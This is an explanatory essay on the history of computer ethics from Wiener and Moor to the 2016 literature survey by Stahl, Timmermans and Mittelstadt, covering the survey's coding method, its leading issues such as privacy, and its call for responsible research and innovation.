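# "The Ethics of Computing" (2016): the literature survey by Stahl, Timmermans and Mittelstadt, and AI ethics as its sequel

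## Computer ethics before the survey

Computer ethics is the academic study of the moral questions that computers and their uses raise, such as who may look at a person's records, or who is responsible when a faulty program causes harm. The field got going in the 1980s, as personal computers reached offices and homes, and within thirty years it had its own textbooks, journals and conferences. In *The Ethics of Computing* (2016), Stahl, Timmermans and Mittelstadt presented what they called the first comprehensive survey of the field's mainstream academic literature. They ended with a call for responsible research and innovation, an approach that builds reflection and public engagement into research while it is under way. Stahl has since argued that the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) largely continues computer ethics, and whether he is right depends a good deal on what computer ethics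 was.

### Two early warnings

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked for part of the Second World War on an anti-aircraft gun that had to track a plane and predict its path. The work led him to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, and left him with a lasting unease about automation. He thought he owed the public a warning, and an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his autobiography on the decision to go from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about what was coming.

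Wiener (1960) gave the most exact version of the warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He thought game-playing programs had already refuted the common assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what its maker put in, so that the maker can always step in and change course. A checkers program of the time could use its past games to adjust the weight it gave to factors such as pieces lost or mobility, and after 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat its programmer. Speed alone could make a machine dangerous, even one no cleverer than people, because if people understand what it is doing only after it has finished, their criticism comes too late to matter.

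A machine's speed becomes dangerous when someone has also given it the wrong goal. One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Another was a machine trained on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the expense of the country's survival. Wiener concluded that where nobody can intervene in time, people had better check beforehand that the goal they give the machine is what they actually want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

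In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that crudely imitated a psychotherapist's first interview with a patient. Some psychiatrists took it as a sign that automated therapy was near, and people at MIT confided in it even though they knew what it was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* (2001), Weizenbaum worried that viewing human beings as information processors was strengthening a tendency to see them as mere machines. He made the case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Wiener's precautions don't address this worry, because ELIZA was slow, well understood and easy to switch off, and it did exactly what Weizenbaum had written it to do.

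The philosopher Terrell Bynum, who wrote that encyclopedia entry and much of the field's history, calls Wiener the founder of computer ethics, a judgement made in hindsight. Wiener never used the name, scholars largely ignored this side of his work for decades, and the man who coined the name had not read that work. Later writing, up to the 1980s, continued with the same topics but was mostly not influenced by him.

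### 1985: Moor and Johnson

Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, coined the name "computer ethics". In 1976 he noticed that cases in his course often got harder, or changed character, once a computer was involved. He proposed a new branch of applied ethics for problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology", and toured American conferences with a starter kit for teachers. Bynum took up the cause, announcing an essay competition in 1983 in *Metaphilosophy*, the journal he edited, and printing the winner in a special issue in 1985.

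The winner was James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) asked what makes computers special enough to need their own ethical attention. He answered that they are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical steps between the two. The same computer may run a payroll today and a hospital ward tomorrow. Being cheap and plentiful would not be enough to make computers special, since pencils are too.

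Moor argued that because logic applies everywhere, computers will spread everywhere and let people do things that nobody could do before. For many of those things, no rule will exist, or the existing rule will fit badly. Moor called this a policy vacuum. The job of computer ethics, in his view, is to work out and justify policies to fill such vacuums. He did not count every wrong involving a computer as a problem for the field. Stealing office computers, for example, is wrong, but the law of theft covers it and the fact that the stolen goods are computers is incidental.

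Moor's worked example was the ownership of programs. Legislators who want to protect software as intellectual property must first decide what kind of property a program is. If it is the expression of an idea, copyright is the natural protection. If it is a process, patent law fits better. If it is more like an algorithm or a bare idea, perhaps nobody can own it. It is also unclear whether the version a machine reads is a copy of the version a human reads. The lack of a policy therefore reflects an underlying confusion about what a program is, which Moor called a conceptual vacuum.

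The muddle matters in practice, for example when a rival rewrites a program, step for step, in another programming language. The rival has taken the program if a program is a process, but if it is a text, the answer depends on whether a translation counts as a copy. The choice of concept therefore partly determines the facts, including whether there are two programs or one. Once legislators have made that choice, they still have to explain why intellectual property deserves protection at all.

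For readers who doubted his talk of a computer revolution, Moor also argued that computer operations are mostly invisible, which leaves people who see only the inputs and outputs vulnerable. A bank programmer can divert leftover fractions of a cent into his own account. SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, favoured the airline's own flights, and a bankrupt competitor sued over it. Even an honest programmer has to decide whether to list airlines alphabetically and how many to show at once, and each decision builds in a preference that the travel agent never sees. Some calculations are also too long for anyone to check.

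All this makes a good case that gaps will keep appearing and need work, but it does not show that filling them requires a new morality. Deborah Johnson thought that it didn't. Her textbook *Computer Ethics*, also published in 1985, was the first major one in the field. She wrote that computers "pose new versions of standard moral problems", and she organised the subject around the ownership of software, privacy, the responsibilities of computer professionals, and the fair distribution of technology and power. University courses in the English-speaking world used the book for more than a decade, so her choice of topics largely determined what the field covered.

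### What the field worried about

A year later, in 1986, Richard Mason's *Four Ethical Issues of the Information Age* brought the same concerns to business schools. It addressed the people who design and study information systems for organisations. Mason wrote that the issues were "many and varied" but focused on four: privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility, or PAPA for short.

For Mason, privacy is the question of what people must reveal about themselves, under what conditions and with what safeguards. He worried especially about merged records, because a person may happily give one fact to one office and a second fact to another without wanting anyone to hold both. In one case, Massachusetts officials sent the Social Security numbers of welfare recipients to some 117 banks, and the first pass identified about 1,600 people who might have had too much money in their accounts.

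Accuracy concerns who is responsible for errors and how to compensate the people harmed by them. Mason told the story of Louis Marches, who walked to his bank every month for more than twenty years to pay his mortgage and had the teller stamp his coupon book. One month the bank's computer showed no payment. The stamped book proved he had paid, but the staff trusted the computer record, and the bank foreclosed. His wife, who was recovering from a heart attack, collapsed at the news and had a stroke that paralysed her right side. The couple eventually received $268,000.

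Under property, Mason asked who owns information and the channels that carry it. His main case was the expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's knowledge. He asked who owns a medical program that engineers build from doctors' knowledge, and what the doctors get in return. He compared the doctors to the silk weavers of Lyon, whose skill was built into the Jacquard loom and so passed to the loom's owner. Accessibility, lastly, concerns what information people have a right to obtain and whether they have the education, equipment and money to do so. Public libraries had let people read an index for free, but using the computerised version meant buying a terminal and paying fees.

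Mason argued from anecdotes, and he admitted that one of them had probably been embellished as it was retold. PAPA is a memorable checklist from a well-placed observer, but it does not describe what researchers write about.

Bynum's 2001 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a longer list of seven headings: work, crime, privacy (with anonymity), intellectual property, professional responsibility, globalisation, and metaethics, or questions about the nature of the field itself. Johnson, Mason and Bynum all list privacy and ownership, and Johnson's fair distribution of technology is close to Mason's accessibility. Only Mason has a heading for accuracy, and only Bynum has headings for crime and work, although Mason's story of the weavers is plainly about work. Globalisation is on the list largely because of the internet, which had left lawyers asking whose rules on free speech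 or fraud apply when a message crosses a border. Like Mason, Bynum offered his headings as representative examples and did not base them on a count.

### Does computing need an ethics of its own?

The longest-running quarrel in the field began in the 1970s between Maner and Johnson, who were colleagues at Old Dominion. *Computer and Information Ethics*, Bynum's later version of his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it the uniqueness debate. Maner gave his side in a 1995 lecture. When people meet an unfamiliar moral problem, they usually look for a familiar one that resembles it and apply the same intuitions. Maner claimed that some computing problems have no satisfactory counterpart outside computing, so people have to find new values and principles for them.

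Johnson agreed that computers raise specific questions nobody had asked before, such as whether the law should protect ownership of software. But she called these questions "new species of old moral issues", in this case an issue about property, and saw no need to add to ethical theory.

Maner and Johnson both accepted that computing raises new questions, but they disagreed over whether the answers require new principles. Maner's argument is flawed because failing to find an analogy may only mean that nobody has found one yet. A case with no close analogue can also still fall under a general principle, such as the principle that one should not deceive people. Moor's policy vacuums don't support Maner either, because a missing policy does not imply a missing principle. Moor himself held that computer ethics needs general ethical theory to say what is good and what rights people have. Maner's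 position holds only as the practical point that computing raises enough hard cases to keep specialists busy, which Johnson could accept.

Predictions about the field's future showed a similar split. Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska argued in 1995 that computer ethics would grow into a global ethic, because networks cross borders and rules for them work only if most users everywhere respect them. Johnson predicted in 1999 that computer ethics would merge into ordinary ethics and disappear as a separate subject. It has not disappeared yet, and a 2021 European survey, *The teaching of computer ethics on computer science and related degree programmes*, still describes it as "an academic field in its own right" with unique issues.

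The name "computer ethics", however, started to fall out of use. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, points out that it made sense when computers were big, visible boxes but began to sound dated once processors were built into other devices. Many writers moved to "information ethics", and Bynum retitled his entry to include both terms.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi had a more ambitious reason for the new name. He treats everything that exists, including people and computer files, as an informational object with at least some minimal worth. He calls damage to these objects entropy, and his principles require people not to cause it, to prevent it, to remove it, and to help informational objects flourish. Floridi meant this to supplement older ethical theories, which can sometimes override it. To apply the theory, people need to know how much an object's minimal worth counts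 against, say, a person's privacy, but the principles alone do not settle that.

### Codes, conferences and the case for a survey

In 1991 Donald Gotterbarn complained that philosophers paid little attention to the values that guide computing professionals in their daily work. He wanted computer ethics to become a professional ethics, with standards of practice and codes of conduct. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, had already adopted guidelines in 1966 and a code in 1973. Donn Parker, whose committee drafted the code, had collected cases of computer crime in the 1960s and remarked that people entering the computer centre "left their ethics at the door". Gotterbarn helped to write the 1992 version of the ACM code. He also led the joint task force behind a code for software engineers, which the ACM and the engineers' society IEEE adopted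 in 1999.

It is unclear how much influence such codes have. Müller notes that the American electrical and telephone industries won an exemption from the rule that engineers must hold a licence, and suggests that this may be one reason why computer scientists seldom see themselves as bound by an engineer's ethos. Codes can also become outdated. Data & Society's *Ethics Codes*, a history of codes in computing, biomedicine and journalism, notes that the ACM and IEEE guidelines predate the popular internet. The ACM was still using its 1992 text when the survey came out in 2016. The replacement (ACM, 2018) addresses practitioners, students, influencers and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way".

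Academics and practitioners met at ETHICOMP, a conference series that Bynum and Simon Rogerson started in 1995 at De Montfort University in Leicester, where they also set up the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility. People from fourteen countries came to the first meeting. In *20 years of ETHICOMP*, Stahl and Ess (2015) say the series stands out for its outreach to people who build and maintain computer systems, whereas the rival CEPE conferences lean towards philosophers and computer scientists in universities. Stahl and Ess were insiders writing an anniversary editorial, so they were likely to describe the series favourably. They also recall that people in a pub in 1995 would typically not have understood what an interest in ethics and computing meant.

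Bernd Carsten Stahl worked at the Leicester centre and had founded a journal on technology and human interaction in 2005. He wrote the survey with Job Timmermans and Brent Mittelstadt. Mittelstadt had published with Floridi in 2015 on the ethics of big data in biomedicine. Stahl had written *From computer ethics to responsible research and innovation in ICT* (2014) with other colleagues, so by then he already favoured the remedy that the survey proposed in 2016.

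The field already had overviews, and Brey (2009), in *Computer Ethics*, pointed to four from 2004 to 2007 alone. But a handbook or an anthology reflects what its editors consider important, and much of this material came from philosophers writing for one another or for students. The survey appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*, which people who build systems read to catch up on a technical subject. These readers might want to know how often researchers discuss privacy compared with employment, which technologies they have in mind, and whether they recommend anything a programmer could act on. Mason and Bynum had chosen their headings by judgement, and testing that judgement required reading the articles and labelling them.

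## The 2016 survey: its method, issues and technologies

The survey is 38 pages long, and Stahl and colleagues describe it as "a detailed qualitative analysis of the literature". They examined the ethical issues each paper raises, the technologies those issues concern, the ethical theories and research methods the paper uses, its contribution to scholarship and its recommendations. According to a summary of the survey written for a class, the sample was 599 papers published from 2003 to 2012.

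### Reading, labelling and counting

Researchers usually do this kind of analysis by coding, which means labeling papers or passages so that they can count and compare themes. For example, they might label a paper about sensors in the homes of elderly patients "privacy" and "consent" under issues and "smart homes" under technologies. A paper can have several labels under one heading, so the issue counts may add up to more than the number of papers. Researchers can also use the labels to check which issues appear with which technologies.

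The survey cites two different guides to reviewing literature. Tranfield, Denyer and Smart recommended the systematic review in 2003. Reviewers using this method fix their rules for searching and selecting in advance so that others could repeat the work, which makes the counts easier to trust. In Boell and Cecez-Kecmanovic's "hermeneutic" approach of 2014, reviewers adjust their search as they read, so they are less likely to miss an unfamiliar topic. The survey also cites an algorithm for finding clusters in very large networks, which could group labels that often appear in the same papers.

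The subtitle limits the survey to "computing-oriented" literature, which is wider than computer ethics in the narrow sense. In their 2014 article on computer ethics and responsible innovation, Stahl and colleagues had defined the field by its community, the people who attend conferences such as ETHICOMP and CEPE and publish in journals such as *Ethics and Information Technology*. The survey's bibliography extends well beyond that community, to articles from the *Journal of Medical Systems*, the *American Journal of Bioethics*, *MIS Quarterly* and *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine*. Stahl (2021), in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, cited the survey as an example of work on the ethics of computing in neighbouring fields. However, the survey's sample of papers leaves out books, where computer ethicists publish much of their work, according to the 2014 article.

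The bibliography is only a rough guide to the sample. It has about 120 entries, including Aristotle, Kant and several manuals on method, so most of the 599 papers cannot be in it.

Software can cover far more papers than human readers can. Mahieu, van Eck and colleagues (2018), in *From dignity to security protocols*, mapped 8,031 articles on digital ethics published between 2000 and 2016. They took 717 from two specialist journals and found the other 7,314 by giving points to search terms in titles, abstracts and keywords: 5 for "privacy" or "data protection", 3 for "autonomy" or "trust", 2 for any word beginning with "ethic", and 1 for "internet". They included articles that scored at least 10 points. A program then selected the 2,000 most relevant terms and mapped them, placing terms close together if they often occurred in the same title or abstract.

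The 8,031 articles came from 1,906 journals, more than a small team could read. But Mahieu and colleagues concede that their method gives no detailed insight into what individual papers say. It cannot distinguish a paper about privacy from one that mentions it in passing. Their map also cannot show how dominant privacy is, because an article got half the points it needed for inclusion just by using the word. The 599 papers in the 2016 survey are better evidence of privacy's dominance because people read them, provided that the sample does not itself lean towards privacy.

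### The ETICA list

Coding the papers by technology required a list of technologies, and Stahl already had one from his work on ETICA, a European Union project on the ethics of emerging information and communication technology (ICT). The project aimed to identify technologies likely to matter within 10 to 15 years, and the ethical problems they might cause, early enough for policymakers to act. In *ETICA Workshop on Computer Ethics*, Stahl and Flick explain how the list was made and stress that it was an exercise in foresight, meant to describe possible futures, not to predict the actual one.

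The team began with two sets of documents, one from governments and funding bodies and the other from research institutions. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project's official record, the first set gave an insight into political plans for new technology. The team sorted what it found into technologies, application examples and artefacts, and noted the social impacts, critical issues, capabilities and constraints of each. This produced far too many items to analyse, so the team grouped them under broad headings. To find anything it had missed, it also ran focus groups with users, surveyed the leaders of development projects, and compared its results with lists from other futures research.

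Eleven technologies survived:

- affective computing, which recognises or simulates emotions
- ambient intelligence, meaning sensors and computers built into everyday surroundings that respond to the people there
- artificial intelligence
- bioelectronics
- cloud computing
- future internet
- human-machine symbiosis
- neuroelectronics, which connects electronics to the brain and nerves
- quantum computing
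- robotics
- virtual and augmented reality

Some of these are technologies only in a broad sense. *How to address ethics of emerging ICTs*, another account of the project, defines a technology as a high-level socio-technical system that could significantly affect how people interact with the world. A socio-technical system includes the people, organisations and rules around a device as well as the device itself. A home full of sensors would fit this definition, but a new kind of chip would not.

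For the ethical analysis, the ETICA team searched the literature on ICT ethics from 2003 onwards and accepted as an ethical issue whatever the writers presented as one, rather than choosing a moral theory and applying it. In *Bibliometric mapping of computer and information ethics*, Heersmink, van den Hoven and colleagues mapped the field's key terms from more than a thousand titles and abstracts. The ETICA team started with a map of this kind and then reviewed each technology in detail. Where ICT ethics had nothing relevant, the team turned to adjacent fields.

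The survey may well have grown out of this work. Timmermans, the survey's second author, was the first author of ETICA's 2010 report on ethical issues. *FuturICT* (2012), a paper on ethical ICT, lists that report in its bibliography. ETICA paired issues with technologies, as the survey later did, and both literature reviews start in 2003, if the class summary has the dates right.

That evidence is only circumstantial, though, and does not establish that the survey used ETICA's categories. Many of the works the survey cites would fit the eleven headings badly. Radio-frequency identification tags could perhaps go under ambient intelligence, but web data mining, face recognition, telemedicine and online questionnaires have no obvious place. This is unsurprising, since ETICA listed emerging technologies, while the survey covered what researchers had already written. If Stahl, Timmermans and Mittelstadt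 started from the eleven headings, they probably had to add others.

### The leading issues

According to the class summary, privacy was the dominant issue. The summary then lists professionalism, autonomy, agency, trust, consent, research ethics, identity, and inclusion and digital divides. The works cited in the survey, Stahl's other writings and ETICA's analysis give some idea of what these labels cover.

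The prominence of privacy was unsurprising, since Stahl and colleagues had called it the most visible and dominant topic of computer ethics two years earlier. They argued that computers change how people perceive privacy by making information easy to store, process and pass on. Thirteen works in the survey's bibliography have "privacy" in their titles, including articles on the British census, consumer data mining and the policies that govern electronic patient records. ETICA identified newer concerns. In affective computing, for example, these included mass databases of people's emotional states and devices that relay such information to third parties over the internet.

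Professionalism is about the people who build and run the systems. People have long debated whether computing counts as a profession, and whether treating it as one would help with its ethical problems. Among the papers the survey cites, one presents a pledge for computing professionals, another argues for a new rite of passage at graduation, and a third compares the ethics of IT professionals in Japan and China.

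Autonomy and agency are easy to confuse. Autonomy is roughly a person's ability to run their own life. Stahl and Flick report an example from a workshop where technically minded participants discussed the ETICA technologies. A games company that can read its players' emotions could find out which parts of a game are most addictive and which players are likely to get hooked. Agency is the capacity to act, and in this literature the question is often whether a machine can have it. The survey cites Floridi and Sanders on the morality of artificial agents, and Himma on what properties a machine would need to be a moral agent.

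Some technologies could affect both autonomy and agency. ETICA's analysts thought that neuroelectronics might strengthen autonomy by giving people more knowledge of and control over their own minds. They also thought that the same power could lead to a "God complex" that damages both.

The issue of trust is about when people have good reason to rely on a system or its operator. Too much trust is also a problem. ETICA warned that a machine that reads emotions convincingly may lead users to expect more of it than it can do.

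Consent was among the most pressing issues for the workshop's participants when they discussed neuroelectronics, because they doubted that a patient could fully understand what was happening. ETICA's analysis added the harder cases of people with mental illness and convicted criminals. Research ethics overlaps with consent but concerns scholars who use computers to study other people. The survey cites work on online questionnaires, research in virtual worlds and data collection from social media.

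Identity issues range from practical ones, such as identity theft and managing online identities, to metaphysical ones. Stahl and colleagues mention the question of how modern technologies affect people's views of themselves, and participants in the ETICA workshop worried about implants that change a patient's personality, by accident or on purpose.

Digital divides are gaps between people who can use computing and people who cannot. The more a society relies on computers, the more people without access lose, including a say in politics. Workshop participants expected bioelectronics to create a more severe divide. If only the rich can afford devices that enhance human functions, they will gain an unfair advantage on top of the one they already have.

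Stahl takes the survey to suggest that the field's topics "remain largely stable", but the list only partly supports this. Privacy, professional responsibility and access were already in Mason's and Bynum's lists, but neither had a heading for autonomy, agency, trust, consent, research ethics or identity. Ownership and crime, which Bynum listed, are not among the leading issues in the class summary. The survey cites work on intellectual property and software piracy, so these topics had not disappeared, but they no longer seem to have been near the top.

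Part of the change may come from the fields the writers worked in. On the map by Mahieu and colleagues, "autonomy" and "informed consent" belong to a cluster of mostly medical papers, while "security" appears with the work of computer scientists. The survey's bibliography has five works with consent in the title, and four of them come from medicine or bioethics. A survey that includes medical papers on computing will also include the concerns of medical ethics. The new issues would still be real, but they would not show that computer ethicists had changed their minds about what matters.

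### Where AI and robotics stood

AI was plainly not at the centre of the survey. It was one of eleven technologies on the ETICA list, and robotics was another. In the survey's bibliography, eight entries deal with AI, robots or artificial agents, and ten deal with sensors and computing in everyday surroundings, under names such as "ambient intelligence", "pervasive computing" and "smart homes". Four of those ten concern healthcare. The numbers are too small and too close to rank the two groups.

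Five of the eight works on AI are about machine morality, meaning whether artificial agents could be moral agents or how engineers might build moral decision-making into them. The others include a piece on socially assistive robots and one on legislation for social robotics.

The ETICA workshop raised more practical concerns. Its participants asked who is responsible for what an autonomous military robot does, and how reliably a robot trained to kill could identify its targets. They were uneasy about soldiers who work in an office and control a battlefield on the other side of the world. Even their most hopeful suggestion, robots that give medical help remotely, led to an argument about whether they should save only "our side" or civilians too.

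How much AI a survey finds depends a good deal on how broadly it defines AI. Affective computing, ambient intelligence and robotics all use AI techniques, yet ETICA listed each separately. The survey also cites papers on data mining, automated profiling and face recognition, which a coder today might well classify as AI. Six entries have "big data" in their titles, but five of those came out after 2012, outside the decade that the class summary gives for the sample. The authors evidently knew that the subject was growing, but most of this growth came too late to be included in the count.

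### Labelling one article

The survey cites Philip Brey's *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2005. The paper can illustrate how coding works, but the labels that follow are not the ones that Stahl, Timmermans and Mittelstadt gave it.

Ambient intelligence is easy to code as a technology because the ETICA list includes it by name. Privacy is just as easy to code as an issue. Freedom is harder because it is not among the leading issues in the class summary. A coder could file it under autonomy, because a house that makes decisions for its residents takes those decisions away from them. The coder could instead create a new label, which would leave one paper fewer under autonomy.

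The other four labels depend more on the argument than on the subject. Under ethical theory, a coder would write "Kantian" or "utilitarian" only if Brey relied on such a theory, since many writers defend freedom without one. The method is most likely conceptual, because Brey is a philosopher, but it would be empirical if he had interviewed people who live in smart homes. For the contribution, the coder has to decide what the article mainly does, for example whether it clarifies a concept or identifies a new risk. Under recommendations, the coder would record any advice and whom it addresses, such as designers or lawmakers, or "none" if the article gives no advice.

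Mahieu and colleagues' scoring system would treat the same article differently. Its title earns 5 points, all for "privacy". Unless the article appeared in one of the two journals they included in full, it would need 5 more points from its abstract or keywords to be included, for example through "autonomy" and "ethics". Their map also gives a reason to hesitate before coding freedom as autonomy. "Freedom" is in a cluster with law and moral philosophy, while "autonomy" is in the medical cluster, so a coder who merges the two labels also merges two groups of writers who may mean different things.

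## The gaps the survey found and the remedy it proposed

Stahl, Timmermans and Mittelstadt called for responsible research and innovation (RRI) so that ethical reflection on computing would have "practical and manifest consequences", which implies that too little of it had such consequences already. Stahl had made this complaint at greater length in his 2014 article with Grace Eden, Marina Jirotka and Mark Coeckelbergh.

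### Much theory, little fieldwork

According to Stahl and colleagues, many of the leading computer ethicists were philosophers who applied philosophical theories to computing. They usually used deontology (judging an act by duties and principles), consequentialism (judging it by its results) or virtue ethics (judging the character of the person acting). A few writers used the ethics of care to examine gender in computing. Others devised new theories, such as disclosive ethics, which is meant to expose the moral assumptions built into a technology. The survey's bibliography covers many of the same theories, with works by Kant, Bentham and Mill, and by Carol Gilligan on care.

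Most of this work was philosophical argument that criticised the hidden assumptions in a concept, usually in the hope of making the concept clearer. Interviews, experiments and questionnaires played a small part, and Stahl and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that philosophers know that facts about what people do or prefer cannot by themselves show what is right. Sharing software may be wrong even if most respondents think it is fine. The second is that neither philosophers nor computer scientists usually learn how to do social research. The lack of training seems the better explanation, because moral judgements can still depend on such research. For example, a questionnaire can show whether patients understood a consent form, and any moral verdict on the form depends on that.

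The 2014 account describes the people who went to computer ethics conferences. Research on information systems, the study of computing in organisations, is mostly empirical and often uses only a dictionary-style definition of ethics. The survey drew on that literature and on medical journals, so its papers probably contained more fieldwork and less developed theory than the 2014 account suggests.

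Computer ethicists did make recommendations. Stahl later wrote that they had put a good deal of faith in professionalism and had also produced methods for designers. In value-sensitive design, for example, engineers try to build values such as privacy into a system from the beginning, which is something a programmer can act on. Stahl and colleagues knew of such methods in 2014, but they treated this practical turn as a sign that the field was already moving towards RRI. That credits RRI with the most useful work in computer ethics and makes the older field look less practical than it was.

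A partial check comes from *Teaching Ethics in Computing* (2024), in which Brown, Xie and colleagues analysed 100 papers about ethics teaching in university computing courses. Only 41 explained what they meant by ethics, and only five mentioned several ethical theories. Twenty-three described working with an expert from outside computing, usually as a guest speaker. Most of the papers that evaluated their teaching relied on students' opinions or the instructor's reflections, and few tested what students had learned about ethics. The papers' recommendations were rarely broad enough for Brown and colleagues to draw general guidelines from them.

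Here too, people wrote a great deal about ethics and computing but produced little advice that others could reuse. But the review does not confirm that research on computer ethics had the same weakness, let alone that it lacked theory. The papers it covers were mostly by teachers describing their courses, often in six pages or fewer, and Brown and colleagues warn that an instructor may have done things that the paper leaves out. The review also excluded ETHICOMP, where many computer ethicists presented their work. If anything, the philosophers had the opposite problem from the teachers, with plenty of theory but little contact with practice.

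### The case against computer ethics

Stahl and colleagues gave several reasons for looking beyond computer ethics. One was the familiar problem that the word "computer" no longer refers to a distinct kind of object. Another was that computing was merging with nanotechnology, biotechnology and cognitive science, which would make a separate ethics of computing even harder to sustain.

Stahl, Timmermans and Mittelstadt also thought that some standard tools of ethics were reaching their limits. Informed consent works best when a researcher can tell people what will happen to them or their data, but with new computing technology often nobody knows. Traditional ideas of responsibility fit an individual who performs a clearly defined action, but many people and machines may contribute to what a networked system does.

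The complaint that matters most for RRI, which Gotterbarn had made some twenty years earlier, is that computer ethics had little practical relevance. Stahl and colleagues declined to say whether he was right, although they remarked in a footnote that mainstream computer ethics had not put much effort into practical concerns such as policy. They also wrote that the field could overcome all its limitations. Their article therefore explains why RRI might attract computer ethicists, but it doesn't show that computer ethics had failed.

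### What RRI adds

RRI began outside computing, and one of its roots is the phrase "responsible development", which appeared in an American law on nanotechnology research. The early aim was to prevent harm, but supporters later asked for more. In a widely quoted definition, René von Schomberg described RRI as a process in which "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other", with the aim of making innovation and its products ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society.

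Desirability is a demanding standard. An ethics committee can approve a harmless project that nobody needs, but under RRI, researchers should also ask whether the project helps with a serious problem, such as an ageing population. They should ask this early, while they and their funders are still deciding what to study, and involve the public in answering it.

Researchers already had many of RRI's tools, including risk assessments, ethics reviews, public engagement and technology assessment, which dates from the 1970s. Stahl and colleagues call RRI a "meta-responsibility", a responsibility for coordinating all existing responsibilities so that together they lead to good outcomes. Computer ethics can therefore be one component of RRI.

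The European Commission also funded RRI, adopting it as a theme for all research under Horizon 2020, its programme for 2014 to 2020, which was worth more than €70 billion. About €8 to €9 billion of that was for ICT. The funding stream that contained most of the work directly on RRI had €462 million, less than 1 per cent of the total, so RRI's influence depended on whether researchers in the other streams took it seriously. Stahl and colleagues expected some academics to see RRI as a threat to their freedom, and wrote that its success was "by no means certain".

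### Four steps and a house full of sensors

The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, turned RRI into a framework called AREA. Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues explain in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2017) that under this framework researchers should anticipate possible outcomes, reflect on their motives, methods and products, engage with the people concerned, and act on what they learn.

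Suppose a university team has a grant to develop sensors for the homes of older people who live alone. The software learns each resident's routine and alerts a relative if, say, nobody has opened the fridge by noon. To anticipate, the team lists possible consequences, including unintended ones. Relatives may visit less because they trust the sensors, and an insurer may ask for the records. To reflect, the researchers ask why they are doing the project. If the local council supports it mainly to save money on home visits, the system could leave residents lonelier even if it works perfectly.

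Next the team engages with residents (including those who would refuse the sensors), relatives and care workers while it can still change the design. Then it acts. It might keep the detailed data inside the home, send out only the alerts and give residents an off switch, or it might abandon the sensors if residents would rather have a daily phone call.

A philosopher could have raised most of these points in a journal article, as Brey did for ambient intelligence in general. AREA requires the people building the system to raise them and act on them. But the four steps do not settle what the team should do if a daughter wants an hourly record of her father's movements and he objects. Jirotka and colleagues concede that democracies usually have no consensus on what is acceptable or desirable. The team would have to argue about privacy, autonomy and the duties of families, and for that it would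 need the kind of work that computer ethicists had been doing since the 1980s.

### Adapting RRI to computing

To find out how RRI might work in computing, Jirotka and colleagues interviewed researchers in the UK, from PhD students to leading computer scientists, along with staff from the EPSRC and professional bodies. Many researchers liked the idea of questions that would help them reflect on their work, but many also had doubts, which Jirotka and colleagues grouped under product, process, people and purpose.

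The sensor project would run into all four. People could use its product in ways the team never considered. A landlord might use it to check on tenants, for example. The software development process is fast, and a new feature could reach every home within a day with hardly any oversight. So many people would contribute, perhaps including open-source volunteers, that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for a missed alarm. Once the sensors shared data with phones and heating systems, it would be hard to say where the system ended or what its purpose was.

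Jirotka and colleagues used these headings to develop AREA Plus, a version of the framework for ICT. The headings help a team see where problems may arise, but the effects of research remain hard to predict. Some interviewees thought it might be inappropriate even to try to predict the effects of ICT research, because so much depends on how people later use it. If they are right, a team should keep anticipating effects after people have started to use the system, though the research grant may well have run out by then.

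### Would companies take any notice?

The main objection to RRI is that it could become a procedure for grant applicants while companies carry on as before. A research funder can impose conditions on applicants, but not on a firm that pays for its own software. Stahl and colleagues came close to admitting this problem when they wrote that participation in commercial organisations has a place "as user feedback, at best". Jirotka and colleagues add that people can misuse public engagement for their own ends. For example, a sensor company could hold a workshop with residents and mention it in advertising without changing anything in response.

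Jirotka and colleagues reply that most supporters of RRI know about such problems. They say that RRI connects existing approaches, such as research ethics, professional codes and participatory design (in which users help to design a system), rather than imposing a new system of control from above. This reasonably addresses the fear of more bureaucracy, but it does little to address the worry about companies, since a firm that ignores a code of conduct can just as easily ignore a framework that refers to the code.

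Their better evidence is privacy, where they say long debate led to legislation and new design methods. An Irish study, *Perspectives on Computing Ethics* by Gordon, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2021), fits this. The researchers held focus groups in Dublin, including one for people from the ICT industry. When the moderator asked what ethical training developers need, the industry group began with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Ethical concerns can evidently reach companies when a legislature makes them binding, but RRI cannot make them binding by itself.

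Another obstacle the same group described is that many employees never see the "big picture" and have little control over where their code ends up, while managers who do see it may not know how the parts work. A company that wanted to follow AREA would first have to get employees and managers talking to each other.

### What the survey may have missed

The call for RRI depends partly on how well the survey represents what people think about computing, and what a review finds or misses depends heavily on its search words and venues. Brown and colleagues searched 12,844 publications for words beginning with "ethic", found 592 papers, and kept 100. They then looked for papers that used the phrase "responsible computing" without mentioning ethics, and found only two, neither of them relevant. However, they did not try other terms, and 62 of their 100 papers came from a single conference series.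 A survey of computing and ethics can miss work in the same way, because a researcher may write about biased software or disabled users without calling the subject ethics.

Coders' judgement is another source of error. Two members of Brown's team each labelled every paper, then discussed their differences until they agreed completely. That makes the labels consistent, but another pair of coders might have agreed on different ones. Most readers would probably agree that a paper is about privacy, but they could easily disagree about what it contributes or whether its advice is practical. The survey's finding that privacy dominated is therefore more reliable than its findings about contributions and recommendations, which the argument for RRI relies on.

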